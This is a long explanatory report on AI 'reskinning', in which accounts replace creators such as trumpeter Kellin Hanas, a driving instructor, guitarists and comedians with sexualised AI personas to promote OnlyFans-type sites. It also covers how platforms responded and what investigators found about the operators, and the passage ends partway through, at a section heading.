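# The AI copies of trumpet player Kellin Hanas's videos used to promote OnlyFans

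## What happened to Kellin Hanas's trumpet video

Kellin Hanas is a 24-year-old jazz trumpet player and comedian in New York whose short videos have a large following on Instagram and TikTok. In November 2026 she told a British radio broadcaster that Instagram accounts had copied one of her most popular videos and used artificial intelligence (AI) to replace her with a different, heavily sexualised woman. The accounts were promoting OnlyFans, a website where people pay individual creators for content that is often sexual. The technique, known as reskinning, uses AI to replace the person in an existing video while keeping the movements, the setting and often the sound. Hanas said there was nothing in place to stop it. Other performers made similar complaints that autumn.

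Hanas told her story in LBC's *'It made my skin crawl'*, which was still the only detailed report of the case in early December 2026. The article is mostly an interview, but LBC also describes the copying accounts in its own words and tried to contact the people behind them, so those parts don't rely entirely on her. The history of the video, the size of its audience and the discovery of the copy come largely from Hanas. A few of her remarks, especially about how the accounts work, are guesses.

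### The original video

Hanas has played the trumpet since she was seven. She graduated from her New York conservatory in 2024, according to Manhattan School of Music's *About Kellin Hanas*. She won the jazz division of an international trumpet competition the same year, according to Whitworth University's *Trumpet Festival 2026*, which announces her as its featured artist. In The Other Side of the Bell's *Kellin Hanas Trumpet Interview*, a podcast from spring 2026, she said that she had filmed herself since she was about five, and that her comic clips on TikTok went viral before most of those viewers knew she played an instrument. She then tried combining comedy with the trumpet.

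The copied video is a joke of that kind, modeled on the opening of *The Bachelor*, an American dating series in which women introduce themselves with a few facts about their lives. Hanas calls herself an eligible single lady looking for an eligible single man and says she can cook and clean, and then the video cuts to her playing the trumpet. She filmed it in her college dorm room more than five years before the interview. She moved to New York for college in September 2020, so the video must date from between then and November 2021.

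Hanas estimates that the video has had more than 100 million views across all platforms. The figure seems to combine several postings, because she reposts the clip from time to time and it does well every time. She reposted it a few weeks before she spoke to LBC, and that upload reached 8 million views. She learned of the copies soon afterwards. The repost could plausibly have drawn the copiers' attention, but nobody has established when or where they got the footage.

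### What the copy kept and what it changed

About a week before the interview, a friend called Hanas and sent her a link to an Instagram reel, a short vertical video. Instagram recommends reels to people who don't follow the account that posted them, so an unknown account can reach a very large audience if one clip becomes popular.

Hanas recognised the clip at once. The copy kept her movements, her music, her voice and the background of her room, but replaced her with a curvy blonde woman in a low-cut pink dress, whom LBC describes as AI-generated. It also changed one word of the script, replacing "Kellin" with "Gracie" in the introduction at the start of the video.

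Changing that one word gives the borrowed performance to a character with her own name, who can then reappear in other videos. Whoever made this copy altered the speech, though putting a new figure over the picture didn't require it. They may have generated a new phrase in an imitation of Hanas's voice or made some simpler edit; LBC does not explain how. An invented person who fronts a social media account through AI-generated pictures and video is an AI persona, and the human or business running the account is its operator.

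The script also suited the promotion of OnlyFans. Hanas was making fun of the way women on a dating show present themselves to a man, with the trumpet as the punchline. The same lines about a single lady looking for a single man start to sound like a sales pitch when they come from a persona whose profile leads to OnlyFans.

### Reskinning and deepfakes

News reports often call such videos deepfakes, a term that fits loosely. *Deepfake warning*, by Tali Ramsey of the British consumer organisation Which?, defines a deepfake video as one in which AI has altered a person's face or body so that they appear to be someone else. Taken literally, that covers what happened to Hanas. But in the deepfakes that most people have heard of, the victim is the person viewers think they see. A forger puts a real person's face, usually a famous one, on footage of somebody else, so that the famous person seems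 to recommend an investment or appear in pornography.

Hanas's face is missing from the copy, so a stranger who watches Gracie will not believe that Hanas said or did anything, and will probably never learn that Hanas exists. The copy takes away her credit for a performance that is otherwise still hers. People who know the original, as her friend did, can recognise the playing, the voice and the room.

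*Guitar hero Sophie Lloyd on AI fakes stealing and profiting from her*, the music site Louder's article on reporting by BBC News, uses "reskinning" to mean copying online content, altering it with AI and reposting it on accounts that feature AI-generated characters. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the same BBC reporting in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, adds that the characters reproduce the performers' movements, expressions and surroundings. *A genius OnlyFans marketing hack*, from the internet-culture newsletter Garbage Day, calls the same practice "AI flipping".

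An older version of the practice replaced only the face. 404 Media's *‘AI Instagram Influencers’ Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women’s Bodies* describes operators who, in 2024, were downloading popular reels by real models and sex workers and putting an AI-generated face on the original woman's body. Tom's Guide's *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online* describes a similar swap in a video of a creator talking in her car, which kept her voice, nods and hand gestures. In Hanas's case, the AI copy replaced her body as well. This gives operators many more videos to choose from, because they no longer need footage of someone who already looks the part and can use a video of a musician in a dorm room.

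### The accounts behind the copies

According to LBC, the account that posted the Gracie video had more than 90,000 followers, carried dozens of similar videos and linked to an OnlyFans page. It posted several versions of Hanas's video, with the woman's clothing more revealing each time. Three of these videos came down after Hanas and her followers filed thousands of complaints, but the account stayed up. A second account had cloned the same video with a brown-haired woman of similar build, and that copy was still online when LBC's report appeared.

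The link to OnlyFans explains why someone would make the copies. The site opened in 2016, and creators keep most of what they earn while the company takes a share, according to To Thema Online's *Η επικίνδυνη άνοδος των «προαγωγών» του OnlyFans*. It is known for explicit material, and LBC's *Driving teacher ‘horrified’ after videos stolen and cloned with 'sexualised' AI deepfake*, about a London driving instructor whose videos were copied in the same way that month, calls it an adult website. Reels are free to watch, so they serve as advertising for the operator. Some viewers will open the profile, some of those will follow the link, and a few may pay. Nobody outside the operation knows how many did so in Gracie's case. Hanas says that the copies all went viral, but no view count has been published for them, and the only published measure of the account's reach is its number of followers.

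Hanas believes that nearly everything on the account is other women's videos with the same figure laid on top to see whether the result does well. She is fairly sure she has seen some of the originals, though she names none. The variants of her own clip fit this theory, because they keep the performance the same and change the clothing, which is roughly how someone would test which version draws the most viewers. However, someone trying to dodge a takedown might produce the same pattern.

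Hanas's claim about posting speed is less convincing. She assumes that a human runs the account at some level but that there must be some automation, because "these pages post like 10 times a minute". An account posting at that rate would put up sixty videos in six minutes, and LBC found dozens on the whole account. By "pages" she may mean a large group of accounts, and operators may delete the clips that fail. Even so, ten posts a minute is 14,400 a day, which would take 144 accounts posting a hundred videos each. The figure is best read as her impression of being swamped. Her other estimate, that a successful video gets a new version about fifteen minutes later, is easier to believe, though she gives no posting times to support it. Automation is possible, but the three removed variants do not prove it, since one person with the right software could have made and posted them by hand.

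The operators are unknown. LBC tried to contact both accounts and got no response. OnlyFans ties every account to a verified person, and any AI-generated content has to resemble that person and carry a label, according to Fast Company's *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of is an AI*. If the page linked to Gracie followed those rules, OnlyFans knows the identity of at least one person connected with it, and Gracie looks something like her. But the persona in Fast Company's article had a page that broke the rules and had been earning money anyway, so Gracie's page may have broken them too. The operator could be a real model using AI to advertise herself, an anonymous business with no model, or something in between, and nothing published about the Hanas case establishes which.

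### What Hanas says it cost her

Hanas's first complaint is about her work. She told LBC that she had spent almost twenty years on her craft (seventeen, going by the ages she gives) and that she makes her living from it. She was upset that a computer and "somebody with bad intentions" could immediately clone the result and do what they liked with it. She describes a loss of control over her work and doesn't mention any cancelled bookings or lost income.

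Even so, control over her videos is worth money to her. Months before she found the copies, she said on The Other Side of the Bell that her social media presence was about half the reason she gets the work she has. By then she had over 100,000 followers on Instagram, which had taken nearly ten years to gain, and around 170,000 on TikTok. An account that in her view consists almost entirely of other women's material had over 90,000 followers.

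Her second complaint is about being sexualised, and the earlier podcast interview supports this too. Hanas told LBC that playing the trumpet, in a field that men dominate, brings remarks about trumpeters' kissing and fingers. In the podcast, which was about her career rather than AI, she described receiving sexual messages and marriage proposals since her teens, and a recent comment that criticised both her weight and the force of her playing. She also said that about 95 per cent of the comments she gets are kind, and that posting does her far more good than harm. The AI copy touched on a subject that was already painful for her. She said someone had watched her video and decided it would be better if she were "way better looking".

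She adds that the targets tend to be women and that she has never seen an AI video of a stereotypically attractive man. Her second observation holds up better than the first, because operators evidently copy men's work too, even if they prefer to show it on a woman's body. Garbage Day reported that a male comedian, George Brett Olson, accused an OnlyFans account of using AI to take his stand-up set and even his outfit. The clips showed a woman delivering his jokes and tended to turn sexual towards the end.

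Hanas said she felt angry and "completely helpless because there's nothing in place to stop it from happening". She had no way to prevent the next copy, and nothing in the report contradicts her on that point. Taken literally, though, her statement goes too far, because Instagram lets users report videos, and three copies disappeared after she and her followers did so. Getting them removed took thousands of complaints, and few people without her six-figure following could raise that many. Even then, the account kept posting and the brown-haired version of the video stayed up.

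Meta, which owns Instagram, declined to comment on the case. It pointed LBC to a tool that scans Facebook and Instagram for copies of creators' original videos and lets them take down videos that use their stolen audio. Until recently, the tool had covered only Facebook. LBC did not report whether Hanas had access to it when the copies appeared, or whether she had tried it on them.

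## What other copied creators report

More than a dozen other performers and video makers told journalists in 2025 and 2026 that AI versions of their work showed somebody else in their place. Most describe the copies much as Hanas does, saying that they keep the original room and gestures, and often the voice. Their attempts to get the copies taken down had mixed results, and the accounts weren't all selling the same thing.

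### A driving instructor and her students

The case closest to Hanas's became public in the same week. Aman, a 35-year-old driving instructor from west London, has posted videos of her lessons since 2021, with her students' permission, and has more than 600,000 followers. In November 2026 somebody alerted her to an Instagram account that used her footage and audio but replaced her with a heavily sexualised blonde woman. She told LBC that she couldn't make sense of it until the audio began and she heard her own voice. She first thought the account was trying to gain views and followers, and only later saw that it was promoting OnlyFans.

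Whoever made the videos replaced Aman but kept the real faces of some of her students and members of her family, including younger cousins. Hanas was alone in her dorm room, so the copy of her video hid the only person in it. Aman's students had agreed to appear in a driving lesson on her channel, and now they were in an advertisement for OnlyFans. Strangers could have identified the students from the copy, though not Aman.

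Aman flagged the account to Meta and posted a video asking her followers to report it. Copies started to come down from Instagram, then began appearing on other sites, including TikTok. TikTok told LBC that the account reported to it had been taken down. OnlyFans replied that the AI content LBC had flagged was on Instagram and that nobody was sharing it on OnlyFans. That may well be true, but it doesn't address her complaint that the Instagram videos were sending people to an OnlyFans account.

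Aman described the copyright process as "very lengthy" and wants a quicker one. She also plans to watermark her videos, which could help viewers trace a stolen clip to its source, though someone able to replace the driver in a video could probably remove the watermark too.

Like Hanas, she works in a mostly male field. About three quarters of British driving instructors are men. When she started posting, commenters would ask why a woman was telling a man what to do, but after five years those remarks had nearly stopped. She said the copies put her "20 steps back" because she wants to look professional to her students, especially the young ones, and the AI version of her is not dressed to look professional.

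### Paige Davis's copy came back

Paige Davis, a 34-year-old full-time creator from Los Angeles, was the woman in the car in the face-swapped video that Tom's Guide described, which kept her voice and nods. On 11 July 2026, followers sent her a clip of a dark-haired woman with neck tattoos telling Davis's joke about Gen Z mocking millennials for their side partings. In LBC's *My outfit, my voice and my mannerisms were stolen*, Davis lists what she recognised, down to her dirty seatbelt. Every video on the account showed the same AI woman, and Davis wondered whether all of them had been stolen from somebody. The account dated from March 2026 and originated in Romania. Neither of her interviews mentions a subscription site or any other product, so the motive in her case is unknown.

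Davis posted a video about the theft, and thousands of her followers reported the copy. She told Tom's Guide that within 48 hours all of them had received a notice that the clip did not break Instagram's community standards. Instagram removed the clip after about ten days, but it was back the next day (two days later, according to what Davis told Tom's Guide), with another notice that it broke no rules. She then filed an intellectual property report, which took her 20 minutes and required government identification, timestamps from the videos and formal legal language. Instagram removed the clip again, and she did not report it coming back. The account itself came down after LBC contacted Meta.

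This case is the clearest example of how the type of report can affect the outcome. Thousands of complaints under the community rules got the clip removed for a day or two, while one complaint about ownership got it removed permanently, as far as anyone has reported. A likely reason is that the clip, which shows a woman in a car making a joke about hair, doesn't appear to break rules on nudity or harassment. The problem is where the clip came from, which is what an intellectual property report covers.

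This is a single case, and Meta received the form after a great deal of publicity, which may also have helped. But the case is relevant to Hanas's feeling that nothing was in place to help her. LBC doesn't say what kind of complaints she and her followers filed. If most were ordinary reports like the ones Davis's followers sent, thousands of them may have had less effect than one ownership claim from Hanas herself would have.

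LBC also says that whoever cloned Davis used Muse Image, a Meta feature that let people make AI content from posts on public Instagram accounts. It included all such accounts, Davis's among them, unless their owners opted out. Meta launched the feature on 7 July and withdrew it a few days later after a backlash over privacy. The copy of Davis appeared within days of the launch.

This is all the published evidence for the connection, and it doesn't show that Muse Image played a part, though it could have. In its statement to LBC, Meta described a way to generate images by tagging a public account. The copy of Davis was a video with her voice and movements, which is harder to produce, and the account that posted it was four months older than the feature. If any videos the account posted before the feature launched showed the tattooed woman on a real person's body, the operator was already using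 another tool, but neither interview gives dates for those videos.

### The guitarists

Guitar World's *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements* reports complaints from seven women who play guitar or bass. Sophie Burrell, a guitarist with a large online audience, found her copy when TikTok recommended it to her. It showed an AI character playing her guitar in her room, with the same movements and camera angle. She found it funny at first, but got angry when she saw people engaging with the character. She said the platforms failed to act, so she made a video about it that went viral. According to Burrell, accounts like this use the attention to push people towards whatever they are selling, "which is usually something inappropriate", though she doesn't name a site in connection with her own copy.

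Mari Zaghete, a 19-year-old Brazilian guitarist, had seen players she knew copied before she was copied herself. The copy kept her original audio, setting and facial expressions but showed a different face. She thinks playing videos are easy to reuse because viewers watch the hands and listen to the music, so they are less likely to notice that the person is artificial. This would help explain why a trumpet video appealed to a copier. But Hanas introduces herself to the camera before she plays, Davis only talks, and Aman teaches, so speech clearly doesn't deter operators.

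Alongside Burrell's story, Guitar World reports that accounts are impersonating Larissa Liveir, another Brazilian guitarist. They use her name and photographs together with AI-generated content, and leave comments asking fans to send private messages. She says those conversations can lead to manipulation and scams. The character on Burrell's recording, by contrast, claimed to be someone other than Burrell. Liveir also objects to AI pictures that put women in clothes and poses they would never choose.

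Liveir has repeatedly reported such accounts, but they have multiplied. She says TikTok often replies that there is nothing wrong with them. Her case should be easier to judge, since a moderator could compare the name and photographs with those on her real account. So the missing face can't fully explain a platform's failure to act on Burrell's video. Lauryn Leroy, a metal guitarist, gave another explanation, that it is hard to get a report through to a real person who understands the issue.

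Several other complaints in the article also involve impersonation. Scammers posing as Tanya Yakimova, a Ukrainian guitarist with more than 1.7 million Instagram followers, asked her fans for money and Apple gift cards. Her team later found Telegram groups that were putting her face into pornography. Scammers have also used deepfakes of Becky Baldwin, who plays bass in the band Mercyful Fate, to try to defraud fans. Baldwin adds that, with so many artificial players around, she feels "lumped in with fake players" after almost 15 years of touring and recording.

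These kinds of abuse should be counted separately, although they may well feel like one wave to the women involved. Burrell and Zaghete plainly describe reskinning, as does Sophie Lloyd in her interviews with the BBC. The gift-card scams depended on fans believing they were talking to the real Yakimova, so replacing her with an invented woman would have defeated the purpose.

### Jokes performed by AI women

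The comedians complain about copied words at least as much as copied pictures. Julia Jasunas, a stand-up from Los Angeles, spent years refining a joke about kissing a roommate, and then a blonde AI persona called Aylen Skye performed it. The Standard's *Not funny*, an AFP report, says the persona had over 230,000 Instagram followers and a Meta verification mark before the account disappeared from Instagram. Its TikTok account was still up, with dozens of similar clips and a link to Fanvue, an OnlyFans competitor full of adult content from AI models. Jasunas said she was upset to see her work funnelled into "some sexual thing for profit".

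George Brett Olson, the male comedian whose set and outfit were copied for an AI woman, had much the same experience. He told AFP that the persona, Tiffany Sloane, stood on the same stage and told exactly his joke, "except she butchered the punchline". According to *375 bin takipçili komedyen yapay zeka çıktı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the account started on 11 September 2026 and passed 375,000 followers in about three weeks. One clip drew more than 7 million views in under two weeks.

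Olson posted the two performances side by side on 3 October, and the Sloane account later became inaccessible. Nobody has said whether Instagram or the operator closed it, so the case doesn't show that reporting an account works. When Olson complained, the head of Instagram replied to him personally, but the answer didn't impress him.

It isn't always clear how much of a comedian's video an operator has used. Clubic's *Des comptes Instagram font réciter à leurs avatars IA érotisés des blagues*, which draws on the French broadcaster franceinfo and The New York Times, describes reskinning of real comics' videos, and Olson's stage and outfit fit that description. But Clubic adds that the audiences and their laughter are also computer-generated, and that personas have begun to deliver stolen jokes in French translation and on made-up late-night talk shows, so a translated joke on an invented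 set keeps almost nothing from the original except the writing.

Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes how an AI-generated person recited the words of a 33-year-old creator named Palmer on TikTok. Spam accounts had often reposted her full videos, and she had reported both those and the AI copies without result. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said identity thieves had usually targeted famous people and influencers, and he thought it was new for someone to take an average person's words.

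Some comedians saw the copies do better than their own versions. Olga Namer, an American comedian, saw one of her jokes get a bigger response when an AI performer told it. She concluded in a video that her writing was evidently fine and the problem was her breasts. Clubic, citing franceinfo, also reports that men often comment on the looks of real women comedians, while the AI personas receive only compliments.

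### Copies with something else to sell

Some creators were copied for purposes other than selling sex. Gracie Nielson, a fashion and beauty influencer with over 600,000 TikTok followers, has no connection with the "Gracie" who replaced Hanas. In January 2026, a comment on one of her videos led her to a clip of a woman in a yellow crop top and low-slung jeans, an outfit Nielson also owned. The clip matched, shot for shot, a video she had made months earlier, and the room behind the woman was a corner of Nielson's home in California. She told Business Insider, in *AI influencers are here* (2026), "This is my body, just with somebody else's face."

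The face belonged to Sienna Rose, supposedly a neo-soul singer, with more than 1.5 million monthly listeners on Spotify. She has never performed live, and detection software at Deezer, another streaming service, has flagged her music as AI-generated. One of Nielson's friends had been listening to Rose without suspecting anything. The TikTok account promoted songs, and the copy showed the outfit Nielson had chosen for herself. Nielson was distressed that the copier had kept her body and her house, which Hanas's copier had not done.

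Nielson's video comparing the two clips drew over 2.4 million views. Rose's version has since disappeared, but the article doesn't say who deleted it or whether Nielson reported it. An operator with a music career to protect might have removed it out of embarrassment. The background and movements in at least one other influencer's video closely resemble those in a clip on Rose's page.

Men appear more often among the cases where the product wasn't sexual. Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian who dances in a suit while holding a cup of tea, learned from followers in March that an AI rabbit was doing his routine. The account behind it was selling courses on making money from AI content. LaCapria's *AI guitarist gets thousands of views by copying UK musician's music* also mentions that Kalshi, a prediction market company, cloned a video by Elliott Choy for an advertisement and used AI to change his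 appearance. Unlike the people behind Gracie and Aylen Skye, Kalshi is an identifiable company with a business address.

### Are women the targets?

Hanas's remarks to LBC about women as targets concern both the people whose work is copied and the AI characters that replace them. The evidence about the characters is better.

Nearly all of the personas in these reports are young women, usually with exaggerated figures and few clothes. They include the replacements for Olson, Aman, Jasunas and Grace Roberts, a British car enthusiast. Roberts appeared at a motor race in jeans, and the copy put a blonde woman in a short dress in her place. Krogstad's rabbit is the clearest exception. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Tina Kendall, who studies online culture at Anglia Ruskin University, told the BBC that operators choose conventionally attractive, white, feminine characters because these match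 the dominant standards of beauty and bring in a larger audience.

The word "white" in Kendall's description needs some qualification. Black Enterprise summarises a Glamour magazine investigation into AI personas that operators built from videos of real Black women. Many had exaggerated bodies and some had unnaturally dark skin, which the article connects with old stereotypes. Josephine, a 21-year-old TikTok creator in Sierra Leone, found a dark-skinned avatar performing a dance she had posted almost four years earlier. Operators therefore make personas of more than one race for more than one audience, though nearly all the personas are women.

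Most of the people copied in these reports are women too. According to Clubic, the New York Times critic Jason Zinoman thinks the operators of the comedy accounts steal almost exclusively from young, unknown women whose material is about sex or dating. He points out that no avatar is imitating Dave Chappelle. Omni's *Stulna skämt sprids av sexiga AI-komiker*, a Swedish summary of the same article, says more loosely that the stolen jokes are often women's. Natalie Cuomo, a comedian in New York, thinks copiers have taken seven to ten of her jokes.

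Burrell's explanation is commercial. Many of these accounts promote adult sites, she says, and use female musicians to attract men, often older men who may not realise that they are looking at AI. The choice of material would follow from the choice of customer. A joke about dating told by a young woman needs no rewriting before a female persona can tell it, and the same goes for Hanas's routine about an eligible single lady. An operator who picks scripts for this reason will end up copying mostly women, whether or not he has anything against them. (The women are worse off either way.)

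Olson's case doesn't fit this explanation well. His joke went to a persona whose account linked to OnlyFans, and the operator apparently didn't mind that a man had written and performed it. Clubic reports that avatars also copy other little-known male comics. The original performer's sex matters less once software can replace the whole body, provided the joke still works. *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026), an account of the BBC reporting in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, says that a man who exposes AI musicians online has also found copies of drummers and taekwondo athletes. Louder adds chefs to the list. Neither source gives the sex of the people copied.

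The reporting probably skews the sample toward women. Guitar World was writing about female players and interviewed only women, and a sexualised copy of a female driving instructor makes a stronger news story than a man's stolen recipe video. A man might also take longer to hear about his copy if friends who see an AI woman don't think of him. Nobody appears to have measured the proportion by tracing videos from a large number of these accounts back to the originals. The evidence so far supports Hanas's claim about the personas. Hanas is probably also right that most of the people copied are women, although enough men have been copied that being male doesn't protect a creator.

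Sophie Lloyd told Guitar World that the theft of copyrighted work and identity is a bigger issue than gender bias. The two issues are hard to separate when an operator is looking for material to copy.

### What surveys have measured

No published survey seems to have asked creators whether AI has replaced them in their own videos. The closest surveys cover opinions or broader topics.

Tubefilter, a news site about online video, covered a survey that asked creators whether they worried about losing income to AI avatars with their own accounts. Twenty-one per cent said they weren't concerned at all, and the site took the overall results as a sign that most creators aren't very worried. The survey also asked what they didn't want AI to do. Forty per cent named generating content entirely, and 14 per cent named copying their voice or likeness. The listed answers add up to less than 100 per cent,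 which suggests that each person picked only one, so the creators who chose something else aren't necessarily happy to be copied. A creator who isn't worried about competition from avatars in general can still be furious to find one in a video of her own bedroom.

Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (August 2025) reports that 84 per cent of Americans surveyed agreed or strongly agreed that individuals should have protection from the unauthorised use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas, meaning computer-made imitations of real people. The university's Communication Research Center designed the survey, and the polling company Ipsos conducted it. The survey didn't ask about the use of a performance under another face, so it fits Liveir's complaint better than Hanas's.

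The best figures on direct experience of harm concern sexual deepfakes of young people. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets* (Banerji, 2025) reports on a survey of people aged 13 to 20. One in eight personally knew someone who had been the target of deepfake nude images, and one in 17 had been targets themselves. Those images are harmful because the victim is recognisable. The survey measured a related abuse among young people, so it can't be used to estimate how often adults who post videos for a living have them reskinned.

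Business Insider cites another survey, in which the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy asked about 1,000 senior marketers in Britain and the United States in 2025. Roughly 79 per cent said they were putting more money into AI-generated creator content. The agency works in influencer marketing, so it has an interest in the answer. The result doesn't show how much of that content derives from real people's videos, but it suggests that a convincing persona can find paying customers without a link to OnlyFans.

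There is even less evidence on whether women stop posting. Aman thinks that cases like hers could put women off, particularly in male-dominated professions, but she intends to keep posting with a watermark. Only Olivia Carter, a New York comedian, says that she has cut back. A copycat used an AI woman to tell Carter's joke about asking out a personal trainer, which Carter had once told on Jimmy Fallon's television show, and commenters told the AI woman that she was hot. Carter has stopped sharing new material on social media, partly because she fears that bots will repeat her sets and spoil them for live audiences.

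That reason differs from the one Aman has in mind, and a male comic could have it too. Acting on it still hurts comedians, because they post clips to sell tickets. Michael Smith, a professor of information technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told AFP that AI-driven pages take clicks and money from artists using social media to build an audience, and he asked how many great comedians would be lost if that early stage of a career disappeared. Burrell, Davis and Nielson instead made new videos about the theft, which did very well. Journalists would have a much harder time finding anyone who responded by quietly closing an account.

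### Creators without a following

Davis had the smallest following of the copied creators whose numbers reporters gave, with more than 30,000 followers. She said that far fewer people would have reported the copy without her viral video, and that smaller creators have nobody to report copies for them.

A following also helps creators find out that they have been copied. Followers told Davis and Krogstad, and a commenter told Nielson. Burrell found out through a lucky recommendation. For friends or fans to alert a creator, they have to know the original well enough to recognise it under a new face, and the copy has to spread far enough to reach them. Davis said she would never have known about the clip if it hadn't gone viral.

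Impersonation is easier to notice when the copy keeps the victim's face. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* describes how Kylie Brewer learned in January 2026 that someone had set up an OnlyFans page with AI-generated nudes of her. Strangers recognized her face and wrote to ask whether she had a second account. Nobody would have written to Hanas about Gracie for that reason. Futurism's *Stolen Faces* describes an in-between case involving Bunni, a British OnlyFans creator who was used to people stealing her photographs unaltered. She discovered that a scammer had given her body an AI face and a new identity as a 19-year-old in Spain.

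These cases are a poor guide to how often reskinning happens, because the creators who come forward have had successful videos, and the copies have usually been successful too. Unsuccessful copies of obscure videos go unreported. The interviews would look the same whether there were a few hundred accounts doing this or many thousands.

The interviews are also a poor guide to what a typical complaint achieves. TikTok removed the account copying Aman, and Meta removed the one copying Davis, after LBC asked about them. Most people who fill in a reporting form don't have a broadcaster making enquiries at the same time. On the other hand, creators whose first report worked would have had little reason to contact the press, so the interviews may leave out some quick successes. After Davis's video spread, dozens of people wrote to tell her that they had been through something similar, but nobody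 has published what happened when they filed their own reports.

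## What investigations of the accounts show about operators and income

Copied creators can usually describe what an account took from them, but they seldom know who runs it or what it earns. Since 2024, several newsrooms have investigated the accounts by matching videos with the originals, following the links in the profiles and occasionally talking to an operator. Their reports show fairly well how operators try to make money but contain very few figures for what they earn, and the highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest.

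### The face-swapping accounts of 2024

404 Media's April 2024 report covered operators who still replaced only the face. The reporter compared the personas' videos with the real women's and checked what each profile linked to. One persona, Adrianna Avellino, had 94,000 Instagram followers, about as many as the account that later copied Hanas. Some of her photos were entirely AI-generated, but dozens of her videos showed real women with her face added. The Australian model Ella Cervetto posted a video on 22 March, and Avellino's version appeared two days later. Avellino's profile linked to Fanvue, where a subscription cost $5 a month.

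Another persona, Sophie Skye, had 258,000 followers and sold $20 monthly subscriptions on Patreon, a membership site. Many of her Instagram videos were stolen from a single OnlyFans model. Her paying subscribers on Patreon also got stolen material, which showed her face on the body of a famous porn performer. Nobody has reported what subscribers found behind the paywall in Hanas's case.

The same investigation found YouTube tutorials on the practice, one with 1.7 million views. The maker of another tutorial took his demonstration videos from a stranger with just over 2,000 Instagram followers. This is rare direct evidence that operators also take videos from people with small followings, since most of the creators who talk to journalists have far bigger audiences.

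Two months later, Sternlicht (2024) described how the practice harmed its victims in *Faceswap deepfakes are a growing problem online that’s costing creators millions*, an article for the business magazine Fortune. Ashley Suarez, a model with nearly 500,000 followers, learned that an account under the name Elizabeth Reid was posting her pictures with a different face. The operator made money from fans' gifts and from pornography. People who knew Suarez's videos recognised her parents' house in the background. The same thing had happened to her once before, and she had called the police, deleted her accounts and started seeing a therapist. Her family went into debt paying a company called Takedowns.AI between $2,000 and $3,000 a month to find and remove copies.

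Takedowns.AI also supplied Fortune with the case of Carolina Samani, an OnlyFans creator in Miami. The account that copied her, "Julia Rossi", had 210,000 followers, about half as many as Samani had built up over years. The company's chief executive said face swaps had risen 500 per cent in recent months. That figure isn't much use, because he gave no starting number and his company sells a remedy for the problem.

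The largest review was 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, published in November 2024 and produced with support from the magazine WIRED. Reporters examined more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts, and read guides to the business and the Discord chat channels where operators swapped tips. About 900 of the accounts came from a list by Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech. Many of the accounts used stolen photos or videos, but the report doesn't give the share.

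Elaina St James, an adult creator, told the reporters that her Instagram views had fallen since these accounts spread, from between one and five million a month to under a million in each of the previous ten months. She partly blamed the competition, but said changes to Instagram's algorithm could also have contributed. A drop in views also doesn't necessarily mean a drop in subscribers. Gazetteer SF's *How the uncanny valley could kill the Valley* reported in February 2026 that AI pornography had not yet caused any serious economic shift in the industry.

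Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, said in Marketplace's radio interview *“AI pimping” accounts are exploding on social media* (2024) that nearly all the personas his team saw were women, and that many of the operators had told him they were men. He also said that adult performers were often afraid to report a copy. Meta has banned many of their accounts, and a complaint might make it look more closely at the person complaining. If that fear is common, the number of complaints will understate the copying of adult performers, the group that operators copied first.

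### Musicians, a dancer and a car enthusiast

In 2024 the stolen videos came mainly from models, sex workers and influencers. By 2026 operators could replace the whole body, and they were taking footage of people whose looks had nothing to do with what they were selling.

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, investigated the copying of Sophie Lloyd, a British guitarist who tours with the rapper Machine Gun Kelly and has four million followers across several platforms. It found a Facebook account with hundreds of short videos, fronted by a guitarist called "Mila Vasari". At least three of the videos reproduced Lloyd's music, gestures and facial expressions, according to LaCapria's summary. Vasari's fingers moved strangely, and the strings stayed still when she strummed. The profile linked to Fanvue. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος adds on its website, ot.gr, that somebody in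 Canada appears to run the account and that the BBC found no evidence that Vasari is a real person.

Three of the hundreds of videos have been matched to a source, but the rest may also be copies. A match requires someone to recognise the original, and Lloyd is famous among people who watch guitar videos. Hanas believes that nearly everything on the Gracie account came from other women, which is hard to confirm for the same reason.

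BBC Verify found two more accounts that used AI guitarists and Lloyd's performances to promote sexual material. Louder reports at least four accounts copying her. The extra account may have been selling something else, or nothing, or the accounts may have been counted differently in the two summaries. Separately, people have impersonated Lloyd. She told Guitar World that dozens of strangers had emailed her believing they had been talking to her on video calls for months, and that some had lost large sums.

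Grace Roberts, a British car enthusiast, told the BBC that the copy of her video kept her movements, the background and the people around her. Part of her complaint was that she buys and builds the cars and pays for the cameras, and then someone else downloads the video and makes money from it. None of the summaries includes what Roberts's copier was selling. A copy of Kjetil Krogstad's tea-drinking dance that replaced him with a rabbit drew millions of views, more than his own version, before it disappeared.

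Josephine, the dancer in Sierra Leone, also saw the copy do much better than the original. Black Enterprise, in its account of Glamour UK's investigation, reports that she first thought somebody had tagged her in their own version of the dance, which is common on TikTok. Then she saw that the dancer wasn't a person. Glamour found that many accounts of this kind lead to paid sites with sexual content.

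Sarah Armstrong-Smith, a cybersecurity expert, suggested to Glamour that operators keep enough of a real woman to be convincing and change enough to avoid claims of identity theft or copyright infringement. Her explanation is plausible, but no operator has confirmed it. Changing the woman also lets an operator use one persona across videos taken from different people, which would be enough reason on its own.

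Some operators reach the same customers without copying a performance. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found six AI personas whose accounts had posted fake photos of them with celebrities. The six had a combined following of roughly a million on Instagram, and five had Fanvue pages. One set of photos, showing a persona in a gym with the wrestler John Cena, got more than 3.2 million likes. About two weeks later, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing* on ten more such accounts with nearly three million followers in total. Stolen video is therefore one of several ways to attract attention. If platforms made it harder to use, many operators would probably switch to another method. That would be a real improvement for Hanas but would do little for Instagram.

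### How many accounts, and who runs them

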